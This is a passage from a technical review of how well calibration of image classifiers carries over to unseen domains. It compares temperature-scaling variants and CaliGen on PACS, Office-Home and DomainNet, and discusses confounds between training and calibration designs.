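The consistency-guided temperature halved the average ECE of source-only calibration. Its improvement ratio is (9.06 − 4.31) / (9.06 − 3.60) = 0.87, compared with 0.05 for nearest-cluster calibration. On three of the four targets, its ECE was lower than the oracle's, which is possible because the oracle minimizes the NLL rather than the ECE.

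The exception is Photo, where the network was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 1.30%, and the new method raised this to 8.59%. Choi and colleagues attribute such failures to pre-training on ImageNet, which makes photographs familiar even when Photo is the target. *Expectation Consistency Loss* proves that, under covariate shift, calibration carries over if the inputs with a given confidence have the same average chance of being classified correctly in both domains. Photographs seem to have nearly met this condition, and a method designed for a loss of accuracy probably made the network underconfident on them. The pooled temperatures of Gong and colleagues also did the most harm on easy photographic targets.

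Choi and colleagues also used the shared design to test three other collections: Office-Home, Digits-DG (digits in four styles) and VLCS (photographs from four older datasets). They tried simpler versions of their method too. One penalizes only differences between the confidence scores of two images of the same class, without using style or content.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Digits-DG | VLCS |
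|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only calibration | 9.06 | 9.79 | 11.08 | 14.00 |
| Nearest-cluster calibration | 8.80 | 9.81 | 10.96 | 13.73 |
| Same-class penalty | 6.27 | 5.25 | 6.96 | 13.70 |
| Style term only | 5.09 | 5.51 | 6.82 | 13.10 |
| Content term only | 5.47 | 5.36 | 7.13 | 13.19 |
| Both terms | 4.31 | 4.75 | 6.53 | 12.90 |
| Oracle calibration | 3.60 | 3.05 | 4.74 | 8.69 |

The same-class penalty alone produced about 90% of the improvement on Office-Home and Digits-DG, and 59% on PACS. Any penalty that raises the temperature may therefore provide much of the benefit, and the split into style and content may add a smaller gain. On VLCS, the full method barely beat multi-domain temperature scaling (12.90% against 13.08%), and their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

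Nearest-cluster calibration gave an ECE of 9.81% on Office-Home, no better than the 9.79% from source-only calibration. In the disjoint design of Gong and colleagues, the same method lowered the ECE on the same dataset from 10.45% to 6.98%. The two studies trained their classifiers separately, so their absolute values are not comparable, but the differences within each study support the reasoning behind the disjoint design, that a calibration domain is more useful if the classifier has not been trained on it.

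### One training domain and two calibration domains

The disjoint test on PACS used one domain for training, two for calibration and one as the target. Choi and colleagues ran five methods in this design:

| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average, disjoint | Average, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-cluster calibration | 10.36 | 25.75 | 6.97 | 10.52 | 13.40 | 8.80 |
| Cluster regression | 11.33 | 22.96 | 5.97 | 12.82 | 13.27 | 8.81 |
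| Ensemble | 11.00 | 22.15 | 6.86 | 11.89 | 12.98 | 9.06 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 14.80 | 20.11 | 8.27 | 12.10 | 13.82 | 9.50 |
| Consistency-guided | 9.91 | 14.59 | 11.01 | 12.84 | 12.09 | 4.31 |

All five methods have the same accuracy, 50.20%. Choi and colleagues conclude that their method still calibrates better than the others with fewer calibration domains. It does on average, but its lead over the next best method shrank from 4.5 points in the shared design to 0.9 points in the disjoint design. They give no confidence intervals for the disjoint results, but the interval for their method in the shared design was ±0.93 points, so a 0.9-point lead could be due to chance.

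The consistency-guided temperature's remaining lead depends on one target, Cartoon, where it was 5.5 points better than the next best method. It had the highest ECE of the five methods on Photo and Sketch, though on Sketch it was only 0.02 points above cluster regression. Without Cartoon, its average ECE would be 11.3%, against 9.3% for nearest-cluster calibration, and it would rank fourth.

Average ECE was higher in the disjoint design than in the shared one, by 7.8 points for the consistency-guided temperature (12.09% against 4.31%) and by 3.9 to 4.6 points for the other four methods. Beating other methods within the disjoint design therefore doesn't show that the design is harmless to calibration.

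The new method lost most of its advantage, plausibly because the calibration images in the disjoint design already come from unfamiliar domains. In the shared design, the validation images come from familiar domains, and the swaps make up for this by imitating unfamiliar ones. In the disjoint design, the ordinary NLL should raise the temperature without the swaps. The swaps also have only two domains to draw styles from instead of three. Choi and colleagues don't report the fitted temperatures, which would show whether this explanation is right.

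Sketch goes against the general trend, because with it as the target, all four older methods had a lower ECE in the disjoint design than in the shared one. ECE fell from 13.16% to 10.52% for nearest-cluster calibration and from 15.18% to 12.10% for multi-domain temperature scaling. Sketch was the worst-calibrated target in the shared design, and in DomainNet, unfamiliar calibration domains also helped most on the worst-calibrated targets. However, the classifier also differed between the two designs, and the one in the disjoint design may already have had a lower ECE on sketches before calibration.

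### What changed between the two designs

Choi and colleagues label the rows of their disjoint comparison by the number of calibration domains, two or three. Read in isolation, their results seem to show that a third calibration domain cuts the ECE from 12.09% to 4.31%. But several other things changed along with that number:

| | Shared | Disjoint |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 3 | 1 |
| Calibration domains | 3 | 2 |
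| Calibration domains also used for training | 3 | 0 |
| Images in the training domains, average over targets | about 7,490 | about 2,500 |
| Accuracy | 77.95% | 50.20% |
| ECE of the consistency-guided temperature | 4.31% | 12.09% |

The dataset-hosting site Hugging Face lists about 1,670 photos, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches in PACS. With Photo as the target, the shared design has 8,321 images in its training domains, while a disjoint design that trains on Art has 2,048. Both counts include the validation images. Averaged over all possible arrangements, the disjoint design has exactly a third as many images as the shared design.

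The calibration sample may also have become larger or smaller. Li and colleagues, who introduced PACS, kept 10% of each training domain for validation. With that split, the shared design has about 750 calibration images. The disjoint design has about 500 if it uses 10% of each of two domains, or about 5,000 if it uses both domains in full. Choi and colleagues don't specify which they did. This difference in size probably matters less than the other differences, because fitting one temperature takes little data, but the clustering methods fit many temperatures and could be more sensitive to it.

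It is also unclear which of the three possible training domains Choi and colleagues used for each PACS target, or whether the single ECE reported per target is an average over all three. The choice strongly affects accuracy. In *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (2023), an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 68.1% of cartoons correctly after training on sketches, but only 44.7% after training on photos. If Choi and colleagues used a single training domain for each target, a different choice might have given quite different ECEs, especially on Cartoon.

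Even the number of training domains is debatable, because the network had already learned from ImageNet photographs. If it is then trained on cartoons, it has learned from two domains, so *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) accepts only photos as the training domain for single-domain tests on PACS.

The 27.75-point fall in accuracy alone makes calibration harder, because the network's average confidence must fall by the same amount for it to stay calibrated. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the reported values imply that the consistency-guided network's average confidence was at least 73.6% in the shared design and at most 62.3% in the disjoint one, a drop of at least 11 points. There is no ECE for the uncalibrated network in the disjoint design, so it is unclear whether the calibration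 domains caused this drop or the weaker network was less confident to begin with.

The disjoint results also lack source-only and oracle calibration, so there is no way to compute an improvement ratio. The final ECE is a poor substitute. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, two datasets had similar ECEs on unseen subtypes before temperature scaling (21.7% and 19.3%) but very different ones after it (17.8% and 8.3%). An ECE of 12.09% on PACS could be a large improvement on source-only calibration or no improvement.

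Choi and colleagues report no experiment that varies only the number of calibration domains, and their list of supplementary experiments doesn't include one. PACS would allow a small version. For each of the 12 pairs of training and target domain, an experimenter could fit a separate temperature on each of the two remaining domains and a third on a sample of the same size drawn from both. Held-out images from the training domain would provide the source-only reference. The experiment would need only four trained networks, one for each PACS domain, but it would be limited to two calibration domains, because adding the training domain as a third would make the design shared.

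These confounds matter less to a developer deciding how to use three labelled domains, because that decision also changes the number of domains, the amount of training data and the accuracy together. With the consistency-guided temperature, the shared design had the lower ECE on all four PACS targets and was far more accurate on average. Choi and colleagues did not test a third option, training on two domains and calibrating on the other, which would keep more of the data for training and still provide an unfamiliar calibration domain.

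## What training on a single domain costs in accuracy

A developer with three labelled domains who wants to calibrate on two that the classifier hasn't seen in training has to train on the third alone. On PACS, the design with one training domain was almost 28 percentage points less accurate than the one with three. Gong and colleagues give a similar comparison for Office-Home in an appendix, where they trained and calibrated a classifier on all three non-target domains. All values in the table below are percentages, and those for one training domain are averages over the three possible choices.

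| Target | Accuracy, one training domain | Accuracy, three | ECE, one, source-only | ECE, one, disjoint ensemble | ECE, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 62.30 | 75.55 | 6.09 | 5.98 | 3.35 |
| Product | 60.14 | 73.66 | 6.90 | 4.69 | 2.80 |
| Art | 45.78 | 59.17 | 10.79 | 4.14 | 5.64 |
| Clipart | 37.97 | 45.03 | 18.02 | 11.31 | 16.01 |
| Average | 51.55 | 63.35 | 10.45 | 6.53 | 6.95 |

Training on three domains raised average accuracy by 11.8 points. The gain was over 13 points on Real, Product and Art, but only 7 on Clipart. Average ECE was about the same, at 6.95% for the shared design and 6.53% for the disjoint ensemble.

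The two designs have similar averages, but which one is better calibrated depends on the target. The shared design had lower ECE on Real (by 2.6 points) and Product (by 1.9), while the disjoint design had lower ECE on Art (by 1.5) and Clipart (by 4.7). The disjoint design has the lower overall average only because of Clipart. Over the other three targets, the shared design averages 3.9% and the disjoint design 4.9%. Gong and colleagues suggest that calibration transfers better to Real and Product because they resemble the data the network has already learned from, including the photographs in ImageNet.

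Source-only calibration with one training domain has an ECE of 10.45%. Using the two extra domains only for calibration lowers that ECE by 3.9 points, while using them for both training and calibration lowers it by 3.5 points and raises accuracy by 11.8 points.

The comparison has several confounds, starting with the calibration method. The disjoint figure comes from an ensemble of three methods, which was the best of the four options on these test results. Gong and colleagues don't say how they calibrated the three-domain classifiers, but they contrast them with classifiers calibrated with their own methods, so they probably used ordinary temperature scaling. The difference in method probably matters little, because Choi and colleagues found almost no difference between nearest-cluster and source-only calibration on Office-Home in the shared design.

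Differences in training may matter more than the 0.4-point gap between the two designs. Choi and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.79% for source-only calibration with three training domains on Office-Home, 2.8 points above the figure from Gong and colleagues. There is also no oracle for the three-domain classifiers, so it is unclear how much of their remaining error a better temperature could remove.

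### Variety of domains and amount of data

The three-domain classifiers also had three times as many training images on average, so the gain could have come from the extra images or from the variety of domains. If the extra images produced it, a developer could recover the accuracy by collecting more images from one training domain, and keep the other domains for calibration. If the variety did, each domain withheld from training would lower accuracy by an amount that more images couldn't make up.

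One experiment roughly held the number of images fixed. Zhang and Chen (2022), in *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers on two or three domains of four collections: VLCS, PACS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita, which has photographs of wild animals from camera traps at four locations. With three training domains they used 60% of the images in each. With two, they raised the share to keep the total about the same, which takes roughly 90% of each, and averaged over the three possible pairs. They also trained on single domains, without matching the amount of data. The accuracies on the unseen domain, before any adaptation to it, were:

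| Collection | One domain, fewer images | Two domains | Three domains, same total as two |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 63.0 | 64.5 | 75.0 |
| PACS | 69.2 | 71.3 | 83.5 |
| Office-Home | 53.6 | 58.3 | 65.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 35.7 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Average | 55.4 | 57.4 | 66.5 |

Going from three training domains to two lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 57.4%, although the number of images hardly changed. The amount of data seems to have mattered much less. In another test with three training domains and the same default settings, the method averaged 66.9%, apparently using the usual 80% of each domain. If so, cutting the images by a quarter lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

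The size of the drop is doubtful, however, because one would expect the second domain to help most. Adding it raised accuracy by only 2 points, even though it also roughly doubled the number of images, while adding a third raised accuracy by 9 points with no extra images.

The method may explain this odd pattern. Zhang and Chen give each training domain its own classifier on top of shared features, and train the features so that, for an image from one domain, the other domains' classifiers agree. This needs at least three domains. With two, they gave each domain two classifiers with different starting weights, and with one, they used three classifiers for the same domain. With three domains, their method was no more accurate than ordinary training (69.0% against 69.1% after tuning), so losing a benefit of the method can't explain the two-domain result. But the two-domain workaround may have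 lowered accuracy, which could account for part of the 9 points.

On Office-Home, as on PACS, accuracy depends heavily on which domain the developer keeps for training. With Art as the target, accuracy was 57.8% after training on Real and 40.3% after training on Product. Average accuracy across targets would be 60.8% if the developer picked the best training domain for each target, and 47.6% if they picked the worst. This 13-point difference is as large as the one between training on one domain and training on three. A developer can't identify the best training domain for an unseen target, but Real was best for all three other domains.

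In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared training on one, two, three and six domains, using the PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG datasets. The six were three real domains and three artificial ones, made with MixStyle, which blended the style statistics of images from pairs of the real domains. In most cases, more domains reduced what they call the domain generalization error.

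The two exceptions were the target domains Photo in PACS, where the error fluctuated without a clear trend, and Clipart in Office-Home, where the number of training domains had less effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that Photo may already be close to the training domains, while the other Office-Home domains may cover Clipart poorly. The Clipart result agrees with that of Gong and colleagues, who found that Clipart gained the least accuracy from extra training domains.

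This study measures the error on the target minus the average training error, rather than accuracy. This gap can shrink while a classifier gets worse. A classifier with errors of 2% in training and 40% on the target has a gap of 38 points, while one with errors of 12% and 45% has a gap of 33. Wang and colleagues also don't describe a cap on the total number of images, so the result supports a benefit from adding domains but doesn't show whether it comes from more varied images or from a larger number of them.

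Some evidence favours more data over more domains. *DGSense* (2025), a study of recognizing gestures from WiFi signals, varied both. With 20 real samples per gesture from each training domain, accuracy was 82.5% with four domains and 84.6% with five. With 16 samples per domain, it was 80.5%. That test apparently used five domains, since its accuracy with 20 samples was also 84.6%. Four domains with 20 samples and five with 16 both give 80 real samples per gesture, but accuracy was higher with four domains. Two accuracies from one laboratory are weak evidence, but they suggest that spreading a small number of samples over more domains can stop improving accuracy.

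Training on artificial domains is another way to test what real domains contribute. In *Pseudo Multi-Source Domain Generalization*, Enomoto (2025) trained on one real domain and treated altered copies of its images, such as cartoon versions and outlines, as further domains. The best ResNet-50 accuracy over the same four collections was 55.9%, against 55.2% for the best existing single-domain method. Ordinary training on three real domains reached 69.1% in Zhang and Chen's tests, so the altered copies closed little of the gap, although the two studies used different training settings. Copies in other styles helped a lot on PACS, whose domains differ mainly in style, but much less on the other collections. Enomoto also reports that artificial domains can match or exceed real ones when there is enough data, which would mean that the accuracy lost by training on a single domain depends partly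 on sample size.

A cleaner design would fix the total number of training examples and vary only the number of domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) does this for handwritten digits with different rotations and colours. It divides a fixed number of examples among 3 to 17 training domains and repeats each setting with several random choices of domains and three training seeds each. The repetition matters because the choice of domain can change accuracy as much as the number of domains, as the Office-Home results show. Extending the protocol down to one domain would measure how much accuracy a disjoint design loses.

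### Recent pretrained models

Gong and colleagues built their classifiers from a small network trained only on ImageNet. Starting from a stronger network raises accuracy after training on one domain. Enomoto's best single-domain result rose from 55.9% to 62.0% when a Vision Transformer, a newer type of network, replaced the ResNet-50. This doesn't show that training on one domain instead of three loses less accuracy with a stronger network, because that network would probably also do better after training on three.

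The loss of accuracy could nearly disappear with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP needs no training domain because it can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. According to the survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), CLIP with a ResNet-50 averages 71.8% on Office-Home without further training. That is higher than the 63.35% Gong and colleagues got by training on three domains and the 66.8% Zhang and Chen got with ordinary training of a ResNet-50. A developer who starts from such a model could use every labelled domain for calibration.

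The choice of training domain also seems to matter less. Another survey, *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025), compares methods that adapt CLIP from one training domain to one target. Their accuracy on a given target was similar whichever training domain they used, unlike the ResNet-50's accuracy on Art. However, these methods also use unlabelled target images and rely heavily on labels that CLIP assigns to them. The survey describes this as a weakness because the methods make little use of the training domain.

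Training still improves accuracy a lot on less familiar images. *Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble* (2025) reports that CLIP without further training averages 33.9% on the camera-trap photographs of TerraIncognita, while the paper's method, which trains on three locations and tests on the fourth, reaches 60.8%. At one location, accuracy rises from 19.9% to 58.4%. A developer who kept all the locations for calibration would lose most of that improvement. The comparison doesn't show how much of it training on a single location would provide.

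CLIP needs variety too, though its original training data may already provide it. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested this by training CLIP models on controlled mixtures of domains. More diverse mixtures improved accuracy on unseen domains, but the improvement also depended on which domains were included and how they overlapped. Even with diverse data, the models were less accurate than those that had also seen the tested classes in the target domain.

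High scores on standard collections may therefore overstate how well such models handle an unseen domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that data leakage often compromises these tests, because the pretraining data may already contain similar images. CLIP's pretraining data probably included plenty of clip art, so Clipart is hardly an unseen domain for it. Training on a single domain is thus likely to reduce accuracy only slightly for everyday objects in common styles. For specialized images, such as those from a new sensor, the older results probably give a better estimate of the loss.

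### Why ECE alone cannot settle the trade

A low ECE does not imply high accuracy, as the coin-tossing example showed. Suppose classifier A is right 90% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95, while classifier B is right 50% of the time and always reports 0.5. A's ECE is 5 points and B's is 0, but A is more useful, because a developer who accepts only answers with a confidence above 0.8 would accept all of A's, 90% of which are correct, and none of B's.

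A proper scoring rule accounts for both qualities. It penalizes each prediction, and the expected penalty is lowest when the classifier reports the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score for correctness, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.0925 for A and 0.25 for B.

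The score splits into two parts. Take all predictions with confidence c, and let a be the share of them that are right. Their average penalty is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the calibration term, which is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The second is the refinement term, which is small when the predictions with a given confidence are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Averaging both over all values of c gives the full score:

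| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 5 points | 0 |
| Calibration term | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Refinement term | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Brier score for correctness | 0.0925 | 0.25 |

A perfect correction to A's confidence would remove only the calibration term, 0.0025. With two classes, temperature scaling leaves the refinement term unchanged because it keeps predictions in the same order of confidence. With more classes, it can reorder some predictions, but it still can't improve accuracy. A disjoint design is therefore meant to reduce the calibration term, while additional training domains can reduce both terms.

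Other proper scoring rules split in the same way. Let q be the reported probabilities for all classes, and r the actual class frequencies among inputs with that report. The expected NLL is

−Σₖ rₖ ln qₖ = KL(r ‖ q) − Σₖ rₖ ln rₖ

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the calibration term here, and the entropy of r is the refinement term.

Relying on ECE can lead to choosing an inaccurate classifier. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, saved 51 versions of each classifier during training and used held-out data from the training domains to choose one. On Office-Home, the version with the lowest ECE (in a smoothed variant) was the one from step 0, before any training on these images, in 94.4% of runs. The versions chosen this way were right on only 2.55% of target images. At step 0, a classifier probably gives each of the 65 classes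 a probability near 1/65, or 1.5%, and is right about that often, so its ECE is close to zero.

The Brier score for correctness would not prevent this mistake. A classifier that is right 2.55% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.0255 scores 0.025, far better than A, because it is almost always wrong and reports very low confidence. Comparing designs with different accuracies requires a score that uses the probability of the true class, such as NLL. Choosing by NLL avoided the collapse in the tests of Liu and colleagues. A classifier that gives 65 classes equal probability has an NLL of ln 65, or 4.17, while one that always gives the true class a probability of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69.

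High accuracy does not guarantee a good NLL. When Liu and colleagues chose the version with the highest accuracy on the training domains, its accuracy on the Office-Home targets averaged 60.9%, but its NLL averaged 4.27, slightly worse than the 4.17 that equal probabilities would give. Extreme overconfidence in some runs probably caused this, since NLL has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident error. Fitting a temperature on the target would bring the NLL down to 4.17 or less, because a very high temperature makes all probabilities equal.

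Liu and colleagues limit how much accuracy they give up for calibration. They keep only model versions within 0.5 points of the best accuracy on the training domains, then choose among them by NLL and a calibration error computed for each class. In 360 runs on Office-Home and TerraIncognita, this lowered ECE and NLL on the target compared with choosing by accuracy alone. Target accuracy changed by +0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50. However, the limit applies only to the training domains. Across all 540 runs, including those on PACS, the chosen version lost at least one point of target accuracy in 76 runs.

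A limit of this size would rule out the disjoint design on Office-Home, where it lowers accuracy by 11.8 points. On Real and Product, Gong and colleagues found the shared design better in both accuracy and ECE. On Art, the disjoint design lowers ECE by 1.5 points and accuracy by 13.4. The choice is closer only on Clipart, where the disjoint design lowers ECE by 4.7 points and accuracy by 7.1, and choosing between the designs there would require the NLL of both.

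## What recalibrating on other domains does to the training domain

The disjoint design lowers accuracy partly because temperature scaling uses the labels of a calibration domain only to adjust confidence, when they could also correct wrong predictions. Leelar and Kull (2023), in *Generality-Training of a Classifier for Improved Calibration in Unseen Contexts*, used the labels for both purposes. Their method, CaliGen, retrains only the last layers of a classifier on the calibration domains. They also found that a classifier recalibrated only on other domains becomes less well calibrated on its training domain, which tests on the target domain cannot show.

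### How CaliGen works

The earlier layers of an image network turn a picture into features, called its representation, and the last layers, called the head, turn those features into logits. CaliGen freezes the representation, which is learned from the training domains alone, and adds two hidden layers to the head before the logits. For Office-Home, these layers have 512 and 128 units.

On a standard ResNet-101, which has 2,048 features, the new head has about 1.1 million parameters, but Office-Home provides only two or three thousand calibration images to fit them. In Guo and colleagues' tests, matrix scaling made calibration worse with about ten thousand parameters, so the new head needs protection against overfitting. Leelar and Kull switch off half the hidden units at random in each training step, penalize large weights, and use a fifth of the data to decide when to stop training.

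The method begins with ordinary temperature scaling. For each calibration domain, it fits a separate temperature to the original classifier and divides the logits of that domain's images by it. The resulting probabilities serve as softened labels. For example, if the original classifier is overconfident on sketches, the softened labels for sketches are less confident than its original predictions. CaliGen computes these labels once, then trains the new head to minimize

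loss = (1 − ρ) × NLL + ρ × KL(softened label ‖ new prediction)

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the division of NLL into a calibration term and a refinement term. Leelar and Kull wanted to give calibration more weight, so they multiplied the refinement term by 1 − ρ:

calibration + (1 − ρ) × refinement = (1 − ρ) × NLL + ρ × calibration

The calibration term on the right depends on the true class frequencies among inputs with the same prediction. These frequencies are unknown, so Leelar and Kull replaced them with the softened labels. The approximation is rough because one temperature per domain can't remove every error in confidence. The true frequencies also change as the new head's predictions change during training, while the softened labels stay fixed.

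The loss has a simpler interpretation. Apart from a constant, it equals the NLL against a blended label, which gives weight 1 − ρ to the true class and weight ρ to the softened label. Suppose the original classifier wrongly chooses class 1 for an image of class 2, with softened probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The blended labels are:

| ρ | Class 1 | Class 2 (correct) | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
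| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

At ρ = 0.3, the blended label gives the correct class more weight, so training pushes the head to correct the mistake. At ρ = 0.8, the wrong class gets more weight, so training pushes the head to repeat the mistake with less confidence. Temperature scaling can never correct the mistake.

The measured effect of ρ is consistent with this explanation. On Office-Home and DomainNet, the error rate was lowest at ρ = 0.2 or 0.3 and rose steadily at higher values, while the ECE showed no steady trend. Leelar and Kull used cross-validation to choose ρ from 0.2 to 0.8, selecting for low error rather than low ECE.

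Both the larger head and the new loss seem to matter. On Office-Home, the larger head trained with NLL alone was poorly calibrated. The original head trained with the new loss was also poorly calibrated on average. Leelar and Kull attribute the first result to NLL weighting calibration and refinement equally, but overfitting could also explain it. With unlimited data, minimizing NLL alone would give calibrated probabilities on the calibration domains, but a large head trained on a few images per class can become certain of every label. Softened labels discourage that certainty, even if they estimate the true frequencies poorly.

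Retraining a network's classification layers can improve calibration even without a new domain. In a single-domain experiment, *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks* (2024) froze an image network's convolutional layers and retrained its classification layers from scratch. Calibration improved, while test accuracy stayed roughly the same, at 91.61%. Any accuracy gain from CaliGen therefore probably comes from the labelled images of new domains, not from retraining alone.

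### Why the training domain needs a place in the calibration data

Gong and colleagues fitted their temperatures only on domains not used to train the classifier. When Leelar and Kull did the same, calibration on the training domain got worse. They reported the measurements in supplementary material and added the training domains to the calibration data for their main experiments.

With a single temperature, the loss comes from underconfidence. In the earlier example, a network was right on 88% of images from its training domain and 64% of the pooled calibration images, which here come from two domains. The pooled temperature lowered its confidence from 0.88 to 0.64, 24 points below its accuracy on the training domain.

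Adding an equal share of training-domain images to the pool raises its accuracy to 72%, and the fitted temperature falls to about 2.1. The next table gives the gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, on the training domain and on three possible targets:

| Temperature fitted on | Confidence | Training domain, 88% right | Easy target, 80% right | Medium target, 64% right | Hard target, 55% right |
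|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain | 0.88 | 0 | 8 | 24 | 33 |
| Two calibration domains | 0.64 | 24 | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| All three | 0.72 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 17 |

With one temperature, adding the training domain reduces the gap on that domain and on easy targets but increases it on medium and hard ones. In DomainNet, pooled temperatures made classifiers underconfident on photographic targets. Adding the training domain might have reduced this underconfidence, but it would probably have increased the gap on targets such as Quickdraw.

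A method that varies its correction from image to image can avoid part of this compromise. If familiar and unfamiliar images have different features, the new head in CaliGen can learn to assign lower confidence to the unfamiliar ones. Nearest-cluster calibration can do something similar, because images from the training domain may form clusters with their own temperatures. With either method, an unfamiliar image whose features resemble those of the training domain will still receive too much confidence.

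Leelar and Kull report that CaliGen had a lower ECE than earlier methods on both the training and target domains. How much calibration on the training domain matters depends on where the classifier will be used. A hospital that trains a classifier on its own scans and shares it with other hospitals will probably keep using it too, so it needs good calibration on both its own scans and theirs. A developer who will never use the classifier on the training domain again has less reason to include that domain in calibration.

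### Results on unseen domains

Leelar and Kull used the same arrangements of domains as Gong and colleagues, but they added the training domains to the calibration data. The methods were therefore calibrated on three domains for Office-Home and five for DomainNet. Because the training and calibration domains overlap, the main results can't show how well calibrating on two or three unfamiliar domains alone works.

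On DomainNet, CaliGen's ECE averaged 8.13%, with a standard deviation of 2.57 points. The next best method, Gong and colleagues' cluster ensemble, averaged 9.37%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Leelar and Kull attribute these large deviations to the different combinations of training, calibration and target domains.

The averages differ by only 1.24 points. The standard error of that difference would be about 0.9 points if the standard deviations describe all 60 arrangements and the arrangements were independent. They are not independent, because they reuse six domains. Comparing the two methods arrangement by arrangement would make the test more sensitive. For a developer who can't choose the target, the smaller spread is more useful than the difference in averages. Earlier methods did poorly on the hardest targets, Quickdraw in DomainNet and Clipart in Office-Home, while CaliGen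 clearly improved on the uncalibrated classifier on both.

CaliGen also had the lowest average ECE on Office-Home. With Art as the target, its ECE depended on the training domain:

| Training domain | ECE on Art |
|---|---|
| Clipart | 5.41 |
| Real | 5.76 |
| Product | 8.75 |
| Average | 6.64 |

Results differ by up to 3.3 points depending on the training domain, even when the calibration data cover all three available domains.

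These values are higher than those Gong and colleagues reported for their own methods. Their ensemble had an ECE of 4.14% on Art, compared with 6.64% for CaliGen, and their nearest-cluster calibration averaged 6.44% on DomainNet, compared with 8.13% for CaliGen. The comparison is unreliable because each team trained its own classifiers and only Leelar and Kull included the training domains in the calibration data.

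The size of the test samples may also have raised CaliGen's ECE values. Leelar and Kull computed each ECE on 500 images with 15 bins, then averaged over 20 such samples. If a perfectly calibrated classifier spread 500 predictions evenly over 15 bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 5 points. Averaging over more samples of the same size makes this figure more precise but does not lower it. The effect is smaller when most predictions have very high confidence. It applies to every method in the study, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the values.

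Leelar and Kull also compared the methods by improvement ratio, and CaliGen had the highest ratio on both datasets. It also came first on a third dataset, CIFAR-10-C, which consists of small photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and fog. The training data covered the original images and four mild corruptions, the calibration data added four other mild corruptions, and the target data had seven more corruptions at all levels of severity. Corrupting the same photographs is a much smaller change than switching from photographs to drawings, so this result is weak evidence of how many calibration domains a larger change requires.

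Leelar and Kull adapted a density-ratio method that normally requires unlabelled target images, giving it images from the calibration domains instead. It matched or beat the cluster-based methods, but not CaliGen.

CaliGen also lowered the error rate on unseen domains, which no form of temperature scaling can do. The disjoint design therefore forces less of a trade-off between accuracy and calibration than it seemed to, because the labelled images held back from training the representation can still improve the predictions through the head. The representation limits this gain, however. If a network trained on photographs does not record the features that distinguish two kinds of sketch, a new head cannot recover them.

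### Retraining the whole network

Leelar and Kull ran a further test on Office-Home to find out what is lost by freezing the representation. In this test, they trained the whole network partly on calibration images. They had divided each domain into a large subset of 80% and a small subset of 20%. They retrained the network on the large subset of the training domain and half of the small subset of each calibration domain, then calibrated it on the other halves and the small subset of the training domain.

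With Art for training and Real as the target, the approximate numbers of images in the four designs are:

| Design | Images that train the representation | Images for calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 1,940 from Art | 1,760 from Clipart and Product |
| CaliGen, main experiment | 1,940 from Art | 2,250 from all three |
| Retraining test | 1,940 from Art, 880 from Clipart and Product | 1,370 from all three |
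| Shared | 8,985 from all three | 2,250 from all three |

The retrained network was more accurate than CaliGen on only some targets. CaliGen had a slightly lower error rate on Clipart and Real, so retraining could have improved accuracy only on Art and Product. CaliGen also had the lower ECE, which Leelar and Kull call surprising.

One possible reason is that retraining makes the calibration domains familiar to the network, so they no longer show how far its confidence should fall on a new domain. The smaller calibration sample, about 1,370 images instead of 2,250, could also have contributed, though fitting a single temperature takes little data.

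The small gain in accuracy is consistent with the 11.8 points that Gong and colleagues gained by training on three domains instead of one. They trained their classifiers on 80% of every non-target domain. In the retraining test, the network received only a tenth of each calibration domain, about seven images per class, and was compared with CaliGen, which had already used the labels from those domains to improve its head.

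The test is therefore most relevant to a developer with one large training domain and small labelled samples from two others. Training a new head takes much less computation than retraining the network, and on Office-Home it gave better calibration with similar or lower error on two of the four targets. A developer with thousands of labelled images from every domain would instead need a comparison of CaliGen on a network trained on one domain with ordinary temperature scaling on a network trained on all three.

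## Experiments with four to thirty-one calibration domains

Office-Home, PACS and DomainNet have only four to six domains each, which leaves few for calibration. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) used larger collections in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*. They calibrated image classifiers on 4, 30 and 31 domains and tested them on 14 to 45 others. In all three tests, their method had a lower ECE on unseen domains than a single pooled temperature, and the gain was largest with four calibration domains.

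### Why one temperature can fit the pool but not its domains

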